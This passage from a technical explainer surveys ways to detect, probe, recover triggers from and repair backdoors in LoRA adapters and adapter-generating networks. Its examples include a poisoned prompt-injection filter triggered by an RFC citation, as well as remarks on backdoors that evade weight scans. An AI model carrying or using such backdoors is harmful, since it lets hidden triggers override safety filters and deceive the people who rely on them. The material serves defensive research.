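Suppose the rows for five classes have average weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09. The gap between the two largest is 0.05 and the full range is 0.08, so $Q$ is about 0.63.

Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. With a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the classifiers that had coloured patches as triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. For these, the paper's text reports 2% missed and 9% false alarms, but its detailed results show 16.3% missed at that false-alarm rate.

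This test might suit Tina, because the last layer is what Tina generates for ResNet-20. Adapters for language models need other statistics. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. These statistics measure the size of the update, how much of it lies in a few directions, and whether a few entries are much larger than the rest.

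Each independent direction in a rank-$r$ update has a strength, called a singular value, $\sigma_j$. One of the five statistics is the share of the strongest direction:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}$$

At rank 4, the largest strength's share of the total is 0.625 if the strengths are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and 0.25 if all four are equal. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to have high shares because a rule such as "answer HACKED when this word appears" is simple and can dominate the update.

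Researchers calibrated a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three language models with two to three billion weights. It then correctly classified all the new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 backdoored for each model. With only 50 clean test adapters per model, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The test also closely resembled the calibration. It used the same two kinds of trigger, and its clean adapters came from four of the same eight datasets.

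### Guessing at triggers

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares weight statistics with probing. Its adapters turn a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts meant to override a model's instructions. Poisoned training examples taught the filter to label an attack harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones made the trigger work every time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% with or without the poisoned examples.

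Phrases similar to the trigger also activated the backdoor. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated it 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same form, including NIST and ISO standards (e.g. "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1"), did so only 17% of the time. A tester who tried many standards but no RFC could miss most of the effect.

It is also hard to predict which phrases similar to a trigger will activate the backdoor. Of three Llama-3.2-1B adapters trained on the same poisoned data, two responded to almost any prompt that began with a lowercase "per", including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". Another trigger, made mostly of common words, produced a backdoor in Qwen that responded only to close variants of the phrase. Triggers in task descriptions could vary in the same way, so a tester who finds one would still need to check which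 similar descriptions also activate the backdoor.

The probing method adds each of 21 phrases to the start of known attacks and records how often the filter passes the attacks. It flags an adapter if one phrase gets attacks through much more often than the average, or if the average is high. The table shows how many of 30 backdoored adapters each method detected.

| Method | Backdoored adapters caught |
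|---|---|
| Probing with phrases that include the trigger | 30 |
| Probing with other RFC citations but not the trigger | 30 |
| Probing with no RFC citations | 25 or 26, depending on the statistic |
| Weight statistic | 30 |

None of the methods flagged a clean adapter, but the test included only four clean adapters, and each method's threshold came from those same four. These results therefore provide very little evidence about the false-alarm rate in practice.

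The weight statistic is the standard deviation of the update sizes across the adapter's 196 matrices, with each size adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. It worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model but poorly on a related seven-billion-weight model, where a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 64.5% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The random starting point of training changed the statistic more than the poisoning did.

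Probing transferred better than reading the weights. The probing threshold from the smaller Qwen model correctly classified all the adapters in small tests on the larger Qwen model and on Llama. But a weight threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

The two adapter studies differ on which statistics matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the concentration of an update more informative than its size, but in the token-level study, measures of concentration did little better than guessing. The token-level study averaged over all layers and included the feed-forward matrices, where the backdoor had most of its effect, so the two groups may have been measuring different traces.

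### Recovering part of the trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and tries to name the trigger without running the suspect model. The method first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model, leaving a difference $\Delta W$. It then takes each token $k$ in the vocabulary and measures how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation, $x(k)$:

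$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x(k)\|$$

The representations come from running the original base model, which takes less than 15 minutes and only needs to be done once. The full method averages over several matrices in a layer and takes each token's best standardised score across the early layers.

The raw scores are misleading because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly whatever the task. Even two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean fine-tuned models:

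$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

In a made-up example, a common word scores 8.0, with a clean mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standardised score is only 0.2. The word "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8. In one of Khilar's experiments, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

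The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, one of which had 360 million weights. In a separate detection test, it flagged two of six clean models as backdoored at first, and none after an adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes. It needs about five clean fine-tuned models for comparison but no backdoored ones.

These were fully fine-tuned models, not adapters, and their task was an artificial one about capital cities. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The trace is therefore not the backdoor itself, and a defender who finds it still doesn't know which weights to repair. More generally, adversaries who know how a detector works can defeat it.

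### Large models and missing references

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when investigators have reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, the search method described earlier for diffusion models, takes more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

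A generator such as Text-to-LoRA is small by current standards, which makes its weights easier to analyse, but there are few similar clean generators to compare it with.

If someone altered a published generator, an investigator could compare it with the original. They might adapt Khilar's method to rank descriptions, instead of tokens, by how much the altered weights affect them. In the earlier toy example, the two generators differed only in a unit that responded to the chosen description, so that description would probably rank near the top. This is an inference, and the method would still require several harmlessly modified generators to show what ordinary changes look like.

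If a supplier builds a generator from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. Khilar also cites cryptographic results showing that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. Those results do not cover hypernetworks, but they are a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a generator has no backdoor.

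### One scan covers one network

Scanning only some of the emitted adapters, instead of the generator, can miss a backdoor. In the toy example, the backdoored generator emitted exactly the same classifier as the sound one for every description far enough from the attacker's. Even a perfect detector should pass that classifier because nothing is wrong with it, but that result gives no information about the classifier that the attacker's description would produce. An operator who relies on scans would therefore have to scan each adapter before using it.

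### The geometry of generated adapters

Most detectors are also calibrated on directly trained adapters, which look different from generated ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on the same passages. It measured the size of each update by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also measured how closely the updates for different passages aligned, where 1 means they pointed in the same direction and 0 means their directions were unrelated. The last column shows how much of the collection's variation from zero lay along one shared direction.

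| Language model | Source of the adapters | Average size | Similarity between passages | Share in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning on the text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on the text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
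| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

A detector that treats large updates as suspicious could flag every adapter that SHINE produces, including those without backdoors. SHINE's adapters were about 25 times as large as those from fine-tuning on the text. In the token-level study, backdoors on the smaller Qwen model enlarged the feed-forward updates by only 2% to 3% on average.

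Yang and colleagues measured the concentration in the table across a collection of adapters, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured concentration within a single adapter. SHINE's adapters can all point in nearly the same direction without any one of them having a dominant singular value. The comparison therefore shows that the 20-number detector's calibration may not apply to SHINE's adapters, but not that the detector would misjudge them.

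Detection also depends on which matrices the generator changes. Text-to-LoRA's adapters alter only the query and value projections, so they would supply only half of the 20 numbers and none of the feed-forward updates that carried most of the backdoor in the token-level study.

An operator could recalibrate a detector on the generator's own adapters. If one description in 10,000 triggers a fault, a random sample of 400 adapters has a 96% chance of containing no faulty ones. The operator could use that sample to learn what normal adapters look like and then look for outliers, much as Khilar compares a suspect model with clean ones. This would fail if the generator put the same fault in every adapter, because the fault would then look normal.

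Outliers may be hard to see among SHINE's adapters, even though the adapters are very similar. Two vectors of length 209.4 with a similarity of 0.888 are still about 99 apart, compared with about 12 for two adapters from fine-tuning on the text. A backdoor that changed the weights only slightly could go unnoticed among these ordinary differences.

### Scanning before use

Several defences follow from this work, but most of the evidence for them comes from trained adapters or ordinary networks. The table shows which parts have been tested and which are inferred.

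| Defence | Tested part | Inference for weight generators |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every adapter before use | Scans of trained adapters | The scan also works on generated adapters |
| Compare the weights for paraphrases | Measurements of similarity between generated adapters | A backdoor makes one wording stand out |
| Search for abrupt changes | Trigger searches on finished networks | A similar search can find descriptions |
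| Repair suspect adapters | Repairs of trained adapters with one kind of backdoor | The repair works on generated adapters and other faults |
| Check the encoder and training adapters | Scans of trained adapters | Removing bad sources gives a sound generator |

The calculation for a scan can be very cheap. To find the size of an update $BA$, a program does not need to multiply out the full matrix, because

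$$\|BA\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((B^\top B)(AA^\top)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For Mistral-7B's query projection at rank 8, multiplying out $BA$ takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 8, or about 134 million, multiplications. The two small matrices on the right take 2 × 8 × 8 × 4,096 = 524,288, which is 256 times fewer.

This takes about 27 million multiplications over both projections and all 32 layers, roughly 0.2% of the computation that the medium-sized Text-to-LoRA uses to generate the adapter. Checking for a few unusually large entries takes more computation because the program has to calculate every entry. For the whole adapter, that is about 5.4 billion multiplications, more than a third of the computation used to generate it. In the token-level study, a scan based on size took under one second on one processor thread.

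Probing takes much more computation. With 21 phrases and 60 known attacks, the study's method needs 1,260 runs of the model for each adapter. If each run took as much computation as reading a 64-token question with Mistral-7B, probing an adapter would take about 36,000 times as much as generating it. Probing would still be practical for an operator with 256 combinations of fixed safety policies, because reading all the prompts would take about 22 minutes on the processor assumed earlier.

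An operator with more adapters could scan them all and probe only those the scan flags. Suppose a service generates a million adapters, of which 100 are compromised, and a scan catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Probing the roughly 10,100 flagged adapters would take nearly 15 hours of reading time on the same processor. Meanwhile, users of those adapters could use the model without an adapter, with some loss of quality.

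The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm. The token-level study had four clean adapters on its main model.

### Comparing descriptions

Because a generator can produce many adapters quickly, an operator can also compare adapters with each other. One simple measure is how much the weights change for a given change in the description:

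$$R = \frac{\|h(c_1;\,\phi) - h(c_2;\,\phi)\|}{\|c_1 - c_2\|}$$

In the toy example, the chosen description set $w_3$ to −2 and a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.93 set it to −0.6. The two description vectors are about 0.37 apart, so the change in $w_3$ alone gives $R = 1.4 / 0.37 \approx 3.7$. For two descriptions outside the triggering region, $w_3$ stays at zero, so it contributes nothing to $R$.

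This comparison needs no test questions and no trigger in the data, so it could expose a fault that leaves accuracy on ordinary data unchanged. It should use the full products $BA$, not the separate matrices. For Tina, the operator would also have to keep the starting noise fixed, since otherwise both the noise and the wording would change the weights.

Like the paraphrase sweep described earlier, the comparison would miss a trigger that covers every wording of the task. The operator would then need to compare adapters for similar tasks, such as fraud detection for card payments and for bank transfers. But a large $R$ could then mean only that the tasks need different weights.

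A search could look for the largest values of $R$ without starting from a particular task. Choosing points at random would almost certainly fail, because in Text-to-LoRA's 64-number representation only about one random direction in $10^{24}$ would have a similarity above 0.9 to a chosen description. Optimisation could be much faster if the generator's output changed gradually near the trigger, as it did around the tasks in von Oswald and colleagues' two-number maps. In the toy example, however, $w_3$ is flat outside the triggering region, so the search would have no slope to follow. Starting from a large collection of real descriptions would improve the search's chances of finding the trigger.

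An abrupt change would justify testing the adapter but would not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training often creates "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted but an attacker could exploit. A search might also find a vector that no real description produces, and the fault might then never affect a user.

### Repairing an adapter

*LoRA-Patch* tries to repair adapters without finding the trigger. It computes a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In the experiments, backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean one did. While the model runs, the patch pushes the activations in the last eight layers back towards the base model's refusal direction, without changing the adapter's weights.

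The researchers tested it on five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the average attack success rate and the accuracy on arithmetic problems, in percent.

| Base model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 39.0 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
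| Mistral-7B | 78.2 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |

This is a partial repair, but the three other methods in the comparison never brought the average attack success rate below 71%. An operator who accepted losing about two points of accuracy could patch every adapter without having to decide which ones are suspect. Preparing a patch took about 15 seconds on Llama-3-8B, so 256 policy adapters would take about an hour. A 15-second delay is far too slow for a system that generates new weights for every question.

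The method also depends on a link between the backdoor and refusal, so it would have no obvious use against a backdoor that made a classifier approve fraudulent payments. With Compliance2LoRA, pushing every adapter towards the same refusal behaviour might undo some of the differences between users that the system is meant to create.

Instead of repairing a suspect adapter, the operator can more simply discard it, reword the description and generate another, usually in less than a second. This could avoid a trigger that depends on exact wording, but the generator would remain compromised. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of it may survive a repair that appears to work.

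### Checking the sources

Existing detectors may be most useful before the generator is trained. A developer who uses reconstruction starts with a library of trained adapters, the kind of file that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested. Scanning Text-to-LoRA's 479 adapters at one second each would take about eight minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, the developer would discard about 28 sound adapters and could train replacements.

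The scan would still need calibration for the library's base model and rank. A developer who uses supervised fine-tuning would have to check the task data instead. Both developers should also check that the text encoder matches the official release.

Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on the origin of data and models with filtering and monitoring during use, because no single safeguard is enough. For a weight generator, origin checks are most useful when the developer is honest but a source might be poisoned. These checks protect less against a malicious supplier, who could start with clean sources and add the backdoor later.

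A customer who does not trust the supplier could ask for the training materials and train a second generator. Training Text-to-LoRA to copy 479 adapters took about ten hours, so this is feasible for a generator of that size. The customer could then submit each important description to both generators and compare how the resulting adapters behave. A fault the supplier added after training would be missing from the second generator, but a fault in the shared training materials could appear in both.
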